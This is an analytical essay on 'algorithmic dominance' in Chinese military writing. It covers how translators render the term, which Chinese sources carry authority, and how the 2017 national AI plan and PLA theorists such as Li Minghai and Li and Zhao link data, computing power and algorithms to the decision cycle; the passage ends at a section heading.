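# Algorithmic dominance (算法优势) as a Chinese military goal and its place in national AI strategy

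## What algorithmic advantage means and how to read the Chinese sources

Algorithmic dominance (算法优势, *suanfa youshi*) is a term in Chinese military writing for having algorithms that perceive, plan and decide better or faster than the enemy's. Most of the people who use it belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. They argue that modern sensors collect more than any headquarters staff can read in time, and that software lets a commander decide sooner and better by sorting the material, forecasting the enemy's moves and proposing a response. The side that does this, they argue, wins its battles. The software needs good data and a lot of computing power, so Chinese writers usually discuss algorithms, data and computing power together.

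### Advantage, superiority or dominance

算法, the ordinary Chinese word for an algorithm, combines 算 (*suan*), to calculate, and 法 (*fa*), a method. 优势, the everyday word for an advantage, combines 优 (*you*), superior, and 势 (*shi*), a position or the force that comes with it. It is as common in business pages as in military ones.

Translators render 算法优势 differently. In *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (China Brief, 2019), Howard Wang and John Dotson use "calculation superiority" and give "algorithmic superiority" as an alternative. Pollpeter and Kerrigan use "algorithmic advantage" in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study for the US research organisation CNA. The choice changes what the Chinese author seems to want. An advantage can be small, last an hour or cover a single task such as sorting radar tracks, and the enemy may have an advantage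 in something else at the same time. Superiority suggests a clear overall lead, and dominance suggests an enemy who can no longer compete.

Chinese has a separate construction for that strongest idea. 制空权 is command of the air, literally the power to control it, and PLA writers have coined 制智权, command of intelligence, on the same pattern. It means the ability to use one's own machine intelligence while denying the enemy the use of theirs. Li and Zhao (2020), in *打造未来作战优势链路* (roughly, "Forging the chain of advantage for future operations"), use both 优势 and 制智权 and keep them distinct. Writing in PLA Daily (解放军报), the official newspaper of the armed forces, they urge the PLA to build an 优势 in data, computing power and algorithms, and they treat command of intelligence as the key support for victory. They use an explicit term when they mean control, as in 数据控制权, control over data. "Algorithmic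 advantage" is the translation that claims the least and fits the Chinese best. Translating 优势 as "dominance" erases the distinction and makes an author who wants a better planning tool sound like one who expects to disable the enemy's.

The algorithms that Li and Zhao describe are planning tools. They want software that gathers everything known about an operation and its important targets, including loose associations. It should then find connections in data on forces, weapons and dispositions that a planner could not reach by logic alone. They would train this decision-support algorithm through repeated simulated contests until it grows from "childish" to mature. Li and Zhao also want the results fed to unmanned units. But none of this requires a weapon that picks its own targets, so a claim that algorithmic advantage leads to autonomous weapons needs a separate argument.

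### Stages, cycles and loops

PLA writers divide modern war into stages. In mechanization, machines replace muscle, and armies compete in the range and mobility of their platforms and the destructiveness of their ammunition. In informatization (信息化), which Pollpeter and Kerrigan date to the 1990s, networks and sensors connect the platforms, and armies win by gathering information and denying it to the enemy. Intelligentization (智能化) is the official term for building AI into weapons, command and support. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the kind of war the PLA expects once AI shapes most decisions and many weapons are unmanned. The stages overlap. In a 2020 statement, China's defence ministry said that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress in informatization, and called intelligent military systems a major trend in world military affairs.

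Chinese authors disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is a new stage of war. A contributor to PLA Daily (2019) proposed that a new form of war exists once weapons technology, the organisation of forces and the way commanders use them have all fundamentally changed, with weapons technology as the decisive marker. By that test, the writer counted informatized war as the latest form and saw current conflicts moving towards its advanced stage, with intelligent features becoming more visible. In *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Iida found PLA authors on both sides. Some expect a military revolution like those brought by gunpowder and steam, while two instructors at an infantry college call intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare". The civilian scholars Jia and Wang also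 lean towards continuity in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), a study of AI's effect on the form of war. They regard current AI as a tool for processing data by explicit rules and foresee informatized war fought with intelligent units. On this view, algorithms improve the networks the PLA is already building, and talk of a wholly new kind of war is premature.

Speed matters in the theory because of the decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers call the OODA loop, or the Boyd cycle after the US Air Force officer John Boyd. Whoever completes the cycle faster forces the opponent to react to a situation that has already changed. Li and Zhao want to go as far as trapping the enemy in an endless loop of observing and orienting, so that it never reaches a decision.

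A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that the cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and that drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously in the Nagorno-Karabakh fighting of 2020. This series is weak evidence for AI. Its last entry concerns drones that combine reconnaissance with attack, which is hardly comparable with the cycle of a whole force in 1991. The fall from three days to ten minutes, a factor of more than 400, came from networks and precision weapons and was over by 2003, before machine learning had any large part in war. The case for algorithms has to rest on the same writer's other point, that when the situation changes by the second, decisions drawn from a commander's experience alone come too late.

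The decision cycle applies to any choice a commander makes, while the kill chain covers only the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Another contributor to PLA Daily (2021), writing about precision strikes, listed these steps as detection and identification, tracking and surveillance, the strike, and assessment of the effect, with command and control running throughout. An algorithm can speed up one step, for instance by recognising a vehicle in an image, but the whole chain stays as slow as before if a person needs an hour to approve the shot.

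An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A human "in the loop" approves each attack, while a human "on the loop" supervises the weapon and can stop it. When humans are "out of the loop," no one approves attacks or supervises the weapon.

Chinese authors do not always use these phrases in this sense. Li and Zhao call informatized operations war with the "human in the loop" and intelligentized operations war with "data in the loop". They mean that results used to depend mainly on human intelligence and will come to depend on flows of data. They want machines to do most of the processing of sensor data, with people assisting, but "data in the loop" does not mean dropping human approval of attacks.

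The meaning of "human control" can also depend on the level of command. Iida summarises a 2019 article by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute. They would give AI systems command authority in tactical work such as air, missile and network defence, except in politically sensitive situations or complex surroundings. Commanders planning a campaign could hand over part of their authority to AI. People would still make strategic decisions, including when to start and end the fighting. "Human control" in a Chinese article may therefore refer to decisions by the general staff, without specifying whether people or AI make the decisions at a missile battery.

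### Which texts carry authority

Much foreign commentary on Chinese military AI wrongly quotes colonels as if they spoke for the Central Military Commission, the Party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that commands the PLA. An ordered goal is one the Party or the state has told the PLA to reach, while a theorist's goal is one that an author, often a serving officer, thinks the PLA should have. The Chinese sources can be roughly ranked by how well they can establish whether a goal is ordered or a theorist's.

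Reports to Party congresses and speeches by Xi are the most authoritative Chinese sources. On 18 October 2017, Xi told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Congresses meet once every five years, and such a line shows that the goal is official but little else. Pollpeter and Kerrigan read 52 articles that Chinese outlets published over the following three years and found that PLA researchers did not agree on how to define intelligent warfare.

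Five-year plans and defence white papers come next, together with state plans such as the national AI plan of 2017. In USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, calls five-year plans a vital part of Chinese policy-making because they set specific targets as well as broader goals. The legislature adopted the outline of the fifteenth plan, for 2026 to 2030, at its session of 5 to 12 March 2026, according to Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*. A plan is evidence of what the leadership wants built, but not that anyone has built it. Tang (2026), in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, reads the return of old military items in successive plans as a sign that earlier efforts fell short.

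White papers set out the government's official view of the world, partly for foreign readers. The 2015 paper described war as evolving faster towards informatization. The 2019 paper added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon", which is a forecast rather than an instruction. In December 2024, *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, still treated a change in the PLA's strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones as a possibility.

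The teaching texts of the military academies rank below these. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, whose 2020 edition makes intelligentization a requirement for all the services. Such texts are good evidence of what senior officers learn and which ideas the academies consider respectable, but weaker evidence of how the PLA would fight. For example, the 2013 edition discusses at some length "war control", the precise adjustment of a war's intensity and scope to political aims, but *China Brief* found that the PLA had not clearly codified the idea as warfighting doctrine.

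Signed articles in PLA Daily and in journals are the most common source and the easiest to misuse. They show which ideas military editors will print, and sometimes which ideas the academies are testing, but they are not orders. Li and Zhao's article appeared in February 2020 on the "Military Forum" page, under the column heading 观点争鸣 ("contending views"). Three months later, a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned in the same forum that military AI could draw the great powers into a prisoner's dilemma, break down on poisoned data and tempt states to strike first. That article does not show that the PLA had turned against AI, and the enthusiastic articles call for the same caution.

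Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles, 69 percent of them from PLA Daily, and 31 discussed algorithms, data or computing power. These counts are of limited use because the search terms, "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", were bound to turn up writers who take AI seriously. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also warn that the opinions in these articles may not represent official policy or match what the technology can do.

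Claims by companies and industrial institutes come last. In 2023 a state shipbuilding research institute announced that AI had designed a warship's electrical layout in one day with complete accuracy, a task it said would have taken human designers 300 times as long. Such an announcement proves that a product or demonstration exists and that somebody hopes to sell it. A contract would be evidence that the PLA bought it, but only use or independent testing would show that it works.

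The sources divide fairly clearly between official texts, which order intelligentization, and theorists' writings, which propose algorithmic advantage as a goal. Even in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey, the statement that the side with the algorithmic advantage will understand the battlefield faster rests on two articles, one by Dong Jianmin and one by Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University. China Brief's 2019 study of Li's articles does not treat their ideas as authoritative, because no official doctrinal publication was known to have adopted them. It does take Li's senior post and the articles' publication in state outlets as signs that doctrine writers were considering the ideas.

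The defence chapters of the 2026 five-year plan call for unmanned intelligent combat forces, the means to counter such forces, and an "intelligentized military system" (智能化军事体系). They do not contain the words for algorithm (算法) or computing power. Of the theorists' three ingredients, only data appears, in an instruction to develop and use data resources better.

The digital economy chapter, in the civilian half of the plan, is a partial exception. In it, the leadership orders a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data for the economy, and one section covers improving AI models and algorithms. The chapter mentions no military purpose, but it is linked to defence through military-civil fusion (军民融合), the policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve defence and the reverse. In the defence chapters, the leadership promises a "green channel" to bring advanced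 civilian technology into the armed forces more quickly. Procurement records, rather than the plan, would show whether this includes algorithms.

A goal's absence from published texts is also only limited evidence that the PLA has not been ordered to pursue it, because the Central Military Commission keeps most of its operational orders and combat regulations secret. A goal proposed by theorists can also later become an official order. New regulations on military theory work took effect on 1 March 2026. Tang reports that they set out annual plans and procedures for developing theory, and measures of its contribution to combat effectiveness. Tang expects the wider drive to modernise theory to change the PLA's operational concepts and doctrine over the next several years.

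## 2014 to 2018: the national AI plan and its military clauses

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for AI. Three months later Xi Jinping told a Party congress that the PLA would speed up intelligentization. By then Chinese officers and officials had spent three years watching the Pentagon rethink its technology plans and had seen a computer program beat the best human Go players.

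### The Pentagon as threat and model

The US Defense Department announced its Third Offset Strategy in November 2014. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for an enemy's strength elsewhere. The first was nuclear weapons, and the second was stealth, precision strike and battle networks. For the third, the department looked to software that learns, closer teamwork between soldiers and machines, and autonomous weapons hardened against cyberattack. The American China specialist Elsa Kania explains in an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution that the department acted because China and Russia were becoming near-equals. PLA strategists followed the strategy from the start. Wang Peng and Shao Dan asked in a China Youth Daily headline whom the Americans meant to offset.

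*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of Chinese military writing on AI, reports that the PLA had struggled to keep up when information technology changed warfare, and that its strategists feared AI would open another "generational gap" with the US military. They also worried about a "technological surprise attack" if their own forces stood still.

PLA officers also treated the Third Offset as a model. The uses of AI they thought most promising were much the same as the Pentagon's, including intelligent unmanned weapons and software to support command decisions. Kania found that they took their vocabulary for human-machine teamwork mainly from American writing, often without defining it clearly. The American strategy made China's effort more urgent, but that effort was already under way. A state research programme had supported early AI work since the late 1980s, and Xi had called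 for military innovation in August 2014, before the Americans announced their strategy.

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, to sort drone video with machine learning. Maven came too late to explain China's national AI plan, because Premier Li Keqiang had already put AI into the government's annual work report earlier that spring and the State Council finished the plan on 8 July. But the PLA had the same problem that Maven addressed, since informatization had left its staffs with more data than they could process.

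Deep Green, an older American project, came closer to what PLA authors wanted, and they analysed it in several articles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme in the mid-2000s to build software that would generate possible courses of action for commanders in battle, predict how each might turn out and help them choose. DARPA hoped this would "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle". The planning software that Li and Zhao described in PLA Daily in 2020 would do much the same job.

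### AlphaGo as a lesson in command

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat China's top player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen. Kania found that a game had shaped PLA thinkers' view of AI more than any war had, although they usually draw their lessons from foreign wars. Within weeks of Lee's defeat, the journal China Military Science published a summary of a workshop on the match and what it meant for command decisions. One Chinese commentator compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning against a mighty army.

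The most authoritative reading of AlphaGo came from the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission. In an August 2016 commentary in the Party journal Seeking Truth (求是), the department argued that AlphaGo had demonstrated the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, wargaming and decision support. It called on the PLA to use AI, big data and cloud computing in its new joint command system. Because the department was writing about its own work, the commentary is better evidence of what the PLA wanted than a signed article by an academy lecturer.

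Comparing Go with war overstates what AI can do in battle. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play itself millions of times to learn which moves win. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, faces an enemy who is trying to deceive, and has few past battles to learn from. Simulated battles can make up for that shortage only to the extent that their designers understand how the enemy fights. The PLA would have difficulty checking that understanding because it lacks recent combat experience. Some PLA authors warned against overexcitement at the time, writing that AI was not "all powerful" and should serve actual military requirements.

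Another military scholar, Zhu Qichao, was gloomier. He directed a centre for strategic studies at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Days after Ke Jie's defeat, Zhu (2017) wrote in *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, an article in the English-language China Daily, that AI would make war "more precise, quicker and crueler". He warned that an enemy could corrupt an AI system with malware, and that an uncontrollable system could kill innocent people. It would also be hard to assign blame for a mistake, since the pilot, programmer, procurement officer and commander might all have contributed to it. Zhu wanted an international law on the use of AI as a weapon. So at least one senior PLA academic argued publicly, before the national plan appeared, that AI's speed was a danger as well as an advantage.

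AlphaGo also impressed civilians. In March 2017 Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi and a deputy to the national legislature, asked the government for a national AI strategy. Liu Zheng (2017) reports in *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI* that Lei cited AlphaGo's success to make his case. In the Hoover essay, Kania concludes that fear of superior Western AI, which AlphaGo had demonstrated, contributed to some extent to strong state support. The Obama administration's AI research plan of October 2016 seems to have added to this fear.

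The sequence of Chinese plans supports the conclusion that AlphaGo sped up a policy already under way. The government had included robotics and intelligent manufacturing in its Made in China 2025 programme in May 2015, ten months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It published a three-year programme for AI in May 2016, two months after the match, and listed big data and intelligent robotics among its research megaprojects that August.

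### The plan of July 2017

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划) on 20 July 2017. Kania and three other specialists translated it for DigiChina (*Full Translation*, 2017). The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. It acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

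The plan sets out three dated steps, each with targets for the size of the industry in yuan.

| By | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Place of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | None |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | One of several fields in which AI will be widely used |
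| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Again one of several fields, with deeper use |

Kania converted the 2030 target for the core industry, one trillion yuan, to about 150 billion US dollars. To go from each target to the next, the core industry would have to grow by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. Related industries would have to grow by 38 percent and then 15 percent a year over the same periods. The State Council did not define either category, so the totals depend heavily on which companies the statisticians count. The totals are also a poor guide to military strength, because revenue from a shopping app counts as much as revenue from software that can find a ship in a satellite image.

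Defence appears in both the plan's guiding principles and its targets. The council wanted to integrate AI with the economy, society and national defence, and to "elevate national defense strength" through AI. The specific instructions are in the fourth of the plan's six groups of tasks, which covers military-civil fusion in one paragraph (five sentences in the Chinese text). There the council called for AI to strongly support "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment, and other applications".

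"Military deduction" is a literal translation of 军事推演, which Kania takes to cover planning, analysis, wargaming and simulation. Two of the three named uses therefore concern how commanders think and prepare, which is what the Joint Staff Department had wanted after AlphaGo. The third, defence equipment, could mean anything from a radar to a missile, and the words "other applications" leave the list open. The council did not name any weapons or say whether a machine may choose a target.

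The plan does contain a good deal about autonomy, but in civilian language. The State Council ordered research on "autonomous unmanned systems" such as self-driving cars and ships, factory robots, and machines for work in space, at sea and in the polar regions. Much of this research would also help military drones, since both delivery drones and armed ones have to work out where they are and avoid obstacles. The plan is therefore evidence that China was investing in technology that autonomous weapons need, but not that the council had ordered the weapons themselves.

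In the 2017 plan, the council wanted to "make algorithms the core; data and hardware the foundation" for the key technologies that many industries would share. PLA theorists later used nearly the same three elements to explain how an army wins. The council presented them as a way to make industry competitive and did not connect them with victory in war. The five-year plan of 2026 largely keeps the two goals separate.

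The State Council put civilian bodies in charge of carrying out the plan. A leading group for reform of the science system coordinates the work, and an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology runs it day to day. The plan names no role for the Central Military Commission, so a second document had to connect the civilian and military sides. In August 2017 the ministry and the commission's Science and Technology Commission jointly issued that document, a plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology.

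### How a civilian algorithm is meant to reach a military unit

Military-civil fusion was Party policy before the AI plan appeared. Early in 2017 the leadership created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, chaired by Xi. On 12 March, Xi told PLA deputies to the legislature to deepen the integration of military and civilian work, and described science and technology as the key to modernising the forces, according to Xinhua's *Xi underlines innovation in military upgrading* (2017). The commission sets fusion policy. Within the PLA, the Science and Technology Commission directs research, a role Kania compares roughly to DARPA's, and the Equipment Development Department and the services' equipment offices pay for military applications.

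Under the AI plan, the state pays for basic research that civilians and the military can both use, and opens its testing platforms to both. Research institutes, universities, companies and arms makers are to keep in regular contact. For example, if the navy wanted to find ships in satellite images, it could learn what a private company's image-recognition software can do, and the company could learn what the navy needs. The company may then need a licence for weapons research and production from the state agency that oversees the defence industry. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, received one in 2014.

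The next stage is usually a joint project. iFlytek founded a laboratory for language understanding with the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close ties to military research. By January 2018 the search company Baidu had set up a command and control laboratory with an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. Engineers there have to retrain the software on military data, because a program trained on everyday photographs will do badly on radar images of warships. Common technical standards, which the State Council also ordered, should let the retrained software run on military computers. Finally, an equipment office has to buy the product and a unit has to learn to use it.

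In *Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis*, the Chinese scholars Fang, Li, Xue and colleagues (2020) compared AI with nuclear power and solar cells and recommended that the policy proceed in three steps. The military would first convert civilian results directly to its own use, then develop new technology with civilians, and eventually create demand that drives the civilian market. Their proposal was advice, but it helps to explain why the plan has technology moving in both directions. The State Council also wanted defence research to be used in civilian products.

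By 2017 the PLA had already adopted some commercial products, mostly for routine tasks. A regional command used a machine-translation system from the company YaTrans. The PLA's former armaments department recorded and analysed training exercises with video equipment from Hikvision, which belongs to a state defence group. Some individuals also linked civilian and military work. Li Deyi, who chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and worked on self-driving cars, was also a major general who had served in a PLA research institute for command systems.

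A civilian algorithm is easiest to adapt for military use when the two tasks are closely similar, as in translation. It is much harder when the software needs data that only the armed forces hold, such as the sonar signatures of foreign submarines, which they may be unwilling to share with a private company. The PLA also preferred to buy from the state arms industry, private companies had trouble meeting military standards, and not all of them were eager for the work. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, the director of the Science and Technology Commission, complained of duplication and asked for unified standards. The fusion policy was meant to remove these obstacles, but its existence does not show that they had been removed.

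### Overtaking on the bend

Liu was also the most senior advocate of using AI to pass the United States. In late 2017 Liu called military intelligentization a "rare strategic opportunity" for China to leap ahead through innovation. Liu's favourite image was 弯道超车 (overtaking on a bend), where the car behind can pass because the leader has to slow down. Liu argued that AI would change how military units organise, equip themselves and fight, and that an army that missed the opportunity would suffer: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Liu ran the body that guided the PLA's research agenda, and so had an institutional interest in making the opportunity sound large.

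A newcomer can gain when the technology changes because some of the leader's advantages stop mattering. The United States had led without serious challenge in the technologies behind stealth and precision weapons, but it faced closer competition in AI. Chinese researchers had published more papers on deep learning than Americans by 2014, and Chinese teams dominated the main international image-recognition contest in 2016 and 2017. A newcomer also has less to protect. Kania suggests that China, which had little experience flying manned jets from aircraft carriers, might adopt unmanned ones sooner than a navy with a strong tradition of carrier pilots.

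The Hudson Institute's *Can China Build a World-Class Military Using Artificial Intelligence?* argues that new military technologies have changed the balance of power, and gives the example of the chariot, which dominated war across Eurasia in the second millennium BC. But such a change can favour the country that was already ahead. In the information revolution, Soviet strategists were the first to see that sensors and precision weapons could work as one system, yet the United States had better technology and kept its advantage. Kania thought in 2017 that the PLA had both the ideas and the technical means. The State Council's complaint that year about chips and core algorithms makes it less certain that the PLA had the means.

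Liu's image is also weak because the leader takes the bend too, and the United States was trying to use the same technology through the Third Offset and Maven. Companies were also publishing many of their best tools and algorithms, so an advantage built on published work would be short-lived. Lasting gains would have to come from things that are hard to copy, such as specialised chips, private data and skilled people. LinkedIn data for early 2017 showed 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China. The site has far fewer users in China, so the true gap was smaller, but the State Council agreed that the shortage was serious.

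A late starter also cannot skip every stage of development. Military AI learns from data that sensors collect and networks carry, and the PLA was still building those networks in 2017. Another problem was that senior PLA officers tend to keep decisions to themselves, and new communications had made it easier for them to bypass their subordinates and direct small units. Software that speeds up a brigade's planning saves little time if the brigade must still wait for permission from above. Kania saw that commanders who distrust their subordinates might welcome a machine that replaces their subordinates' judgment, or might trust the machine even less than they trust their subordinates.

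The overtaking argument is therefore more plausible for particular tasks than for a whole army. China could plausibly pull ahead in recognising targets in images, where its civilian companies were already strong and results are easy to measure. Commanding a large joint operation, however, depends on everything the PLA had yet to finish. Seven years after Liu spoke, the Taiwanese researchers Chai and Hsieh reached a similar view. They accept that AI has opened a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap, but judge that American technology restrictions and other pressures will keep it behind in military AI in the short term. They expect the PLA to compensate by concentrating on selected kinds of operation or by combining existing equipment in new ways.

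### The Party congress of October 2017

In the State Council's plan, defence was one of many applications of AI. At the 19th Party Congress, Xi made intelligentization a task for the armed forces in its own right. His instruction to "accelerate" it implies that the work had already begun, and the PLA's research contracts and the Joint Staff Department's commentary confirm this. Xi set no measure of success, and "intelligentization" could cover a drone swarm, a logistics program or a better wargame.

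Within weeks, PLA writers began explaining what intelligentization meant. In November 2017 Zhao Ming urged readers of PLA Daily to board the "fast train" of intelligentization. In December a scholar at the National University of Defense Technology defined the term as a description of the whole military system, made up of people, weapons and ways of fighting. Under that definition, buying AI software would be only a small part of carrying out Xi's order. The PLA would also have to change its training and its theories of war. Almost four years after the congress, Bassler and Noon (2021) reported in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA still had not adopted an official definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it.

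## 2019 to 2020: military theorists make algorithms the deciding factor

In January 2019 Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defense University, proposed an explanation of how AI would help an army win, which Xi Jinping's 2017 order to speed up intelligentization had not given. Li argued that war between advanced armies was becoming a contest of algorithms, and that the side with the better ones would gain the advantage in the war as a whole. A year later Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng described in PLA Daily how data, computing power and algorithms would each serve a different part of the decision cycle.

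### Li Minghai's algorithm game

PLA theorists use the phrase "winning mechanism" (制胜机理) for the process by which one side defeats the other. Li Minghai published two articles on the subject in early 2019, the first in PLA Daily on 15 January and the second in the magazine Qianxian (前线). The second article, as Iida summarises it, argued from economic history that the way people produce things in each age determines how they fight. Craftsmen made swords and spears, factories made tanks and aircraft, and the information industry made information the key to victory. Li Minghai concluded that war must change its form again once AI replaces the human brain in making calculations.

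He expected machines to take over the leading role that information had held in combat, and the "clash of systems", as Wang and Dotson translate it in China Brief, to become an "algorithm game" (算法博弈). A system here is the whole network of sensors, headquarters and weapons, and an army wins an informatized war by breaking up the enemy's network while holding its own together. Intelligentized war would still need such networks, since Li Minghai defined it as resting on an "internet of things" that connects devices of every kind. But his argument concerns first-class armies, and if both sides have good networks, the difference between them is how well their software uses the information.

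Li Minghai blamed the "fog" of battle on data that a staff cannot process in time. He argued that better algorithms clear this backlog, so the commander understands the situation sooner. The software can then "rapidly and accurately predict" how the battle will develop (translated by The Washington Times, 2019) and use that forecast to identify the best way to fight. An army that gets its warning earlier and decides faster can also deploy and attack first. Li therefore called algorithmic advantage the leading element of advantage in war, and thought it might even let an army win without fighting.

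博弈 (*boyi*) means a contest in which each side's best move depends on the other's, as in chess. The phrase 算法博弈 also appears in the Chinese name for algorithmic game theory, which combines computer science with the mathematical study of such contests. Wang and Dotson mention that Professor An Bo has discussed using this theory to plan border patrols and protect infrastructure from terrorists.

Game theory gives a reason to doubt Li Minghai's promise of accurate forecasts. If a border force patrols on a fixed schedule, smugglers learn the schedule, so the force's best plan is often to choose routes partly at random. The smugglers can then work out how often each route is patrolled, but no software can predict which one will be patrolled tonight. An enemy with competent algorithms could hide its intentions from the PLA in the same way.

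Li Minghai gave part of the commander's work to a "digital staff" (数字参谋), and Iida reports that he had several arrangements in mind. People could make the high-level choices that call for creativity while machines process large amounts of data. Dispersed units could also rely on a "cloud brain", a network that gathers information, helps to direct resources and quickly rebuilds itself after a cyberattack. Li Minghai's most radical suggestion was that, if the technology advanced further, neural networks might one day become self-aware and make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Three months later, Yuan Yun and colleagues kept strategic decisions for people and also insisted on human control of any weapon that could cause mass casualties.

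The evidence in Li Minghai's PLA Daily article was thin. One example was an attack on an Islamic State target in Syria in late 2015, in which Russian forces reportedly used ten ground robots and one drone and killed 70 fighters. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show that better algorithms won the fight, because operators can drive such robots by remote control. Li Minghai also wrote that robots attacking in large groups "may produce extremely huge power that exceeds a nuclear weapon's explosion". Taken literally, this would require about three million drones, each carrying five kilograms of explosive, to match the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb.

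The idea was not entirely Li Minghai's. In 2018 Li Fenglei and colleagues at a state-owned missile maker predicted that "victory by algorithm" (算法致胜) would be key to future wars between unmanned forces. Li Minghai's exact post is uncertain. Wang and Dotson describe him as the director of an institute for national security studies, but in the Taiwanese translation of their article he is deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response. Either would be a senior academic post.

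Wang and Dotson connect Li Minghai's theory with war control, the PLA idea of adjusting a war's intensity to suit its political aims. In the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, PLA scholars wrote that a war must not threaten national survival, cause crises at home and abroad at the same time, fundamentally harm the economy, or compromise national development. To escalate safely within these limits, a commander has to know how the enemy will react, which people can't reliably predict. Li's forecasting software might supply that knowledge.

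It might also make leaders overconfident. Western analysts had already accused Chinese strategists of believing that better technology could make the world "safe for war". A commander who trusts a wrong forecast could exceed one of the four limits without noticing.

### How data, computing power and algorithms fit together

Li and Zhao gave the theory a clearer structure on 11 February 2020. They wanted the PLA to build an advantage at each step of the decision cycle, and they named the most important resource for each. The last column of the table applies their scheme to an invented case, the hunt for a lorry-mounted missile launcher.

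| Step | Resource | Task | The hunt for the launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Data | Combine satellite, drone, underwater and electronic sources on one map and one clock | A drone photographs a lorry, and a receiver picks up a radio signal nearby |
| Orient | Computing power | Connect isolated pieces of data and recognise what they show | Software matches the photograph with the signal and identifies a launcher |
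| Decide | Algorithms | Forecast events and compare plans | Software recommends a missile strike before the lorry moves |
| Act | Weapons control | Load targets and routes, and correct the aim on the way | The missile receives its route and adjusts its aim from its own images |

Li and Zhao treated control over data as the first thing the two sides would fight for. To judge the data, they proposed combining cloud storage, cloud computing and "cloud intelligence", which would draw on libraries of facts, rules and models. They called planning and decision-making the key to new combat power. For this, they wanted the PLA to switch from analysing samples to analysing data from every part of the battlefield, using machine-learning methods modelled on brain cells or evolution.

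The division would be less neat in practice. Recognising a launcher in a photograph takes an algorithm, and training a planning algorithm takes a lot of computing power. Every step needs all three resources, and a shortage of one reduces the value of the others. For example, an army gains little from even the best planning software when its drones cannot fly and cloud blocks its satellites' view.

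On the same page of PLA Daily, Zhao Guolin, Liang Nianfeng and Zhou Guangtao described a more concrete use: finding aircraft that are hard to detect because they have switched off their radar and radio. They proposed repeatedly recording the radio, television and satellite signals over a region until software could model normal peacetime conditions. The software would then discard signals from known civilian sources and look for anything that differs from the peacetime pattern, which might reveal a stealth aircraft. This proposal is easier to test than Li Minghai's forecasts, because the PLA could fly its own stealth aircraft past the receivers and check whether the software detects them. The side that had recorded for longest would also have an advantage that its opponent could not remove with better code alone.

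Li and Zhao describe command of intelligence (制智权) as a support that an army needs during this cycle, though foreign summaries can give the impression that the army obtains it at the end. Other theorists added it to the older list of things that armies fight to control. Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng wrote in PLA Daily in 2019 that the struggle for control would shift from information, the sea and the air to intelligence, space and networks.

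Li and Zhao said little about how to make the enemy's software fail, beyond overloading its observation and orientation. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu suggested some methods in PLA Daily (2021), predicting that opponents would respond to intelligentized weapons with information jamming, data decoys and algorithms designed to counter other algorithms. Even simple decoys such as dummy launchers can be enough. If they fool the recognition software, every later step will be directed at a false target, even if it works correctly.

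Command of intelligence is only loosely comparable to command of the air. An air force can count the aircraft it has shot down and see whether enemy bombers still get through, but damaged software leaves no wreckage, and the enemy can run another copy elsewhere. Both sides' AI may also work well at the same time. A commander would therefore find it hard to tell whether the PLA had command of intelligence, and planning as if it did would be dangerous.

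### A shipbuilding institute's version

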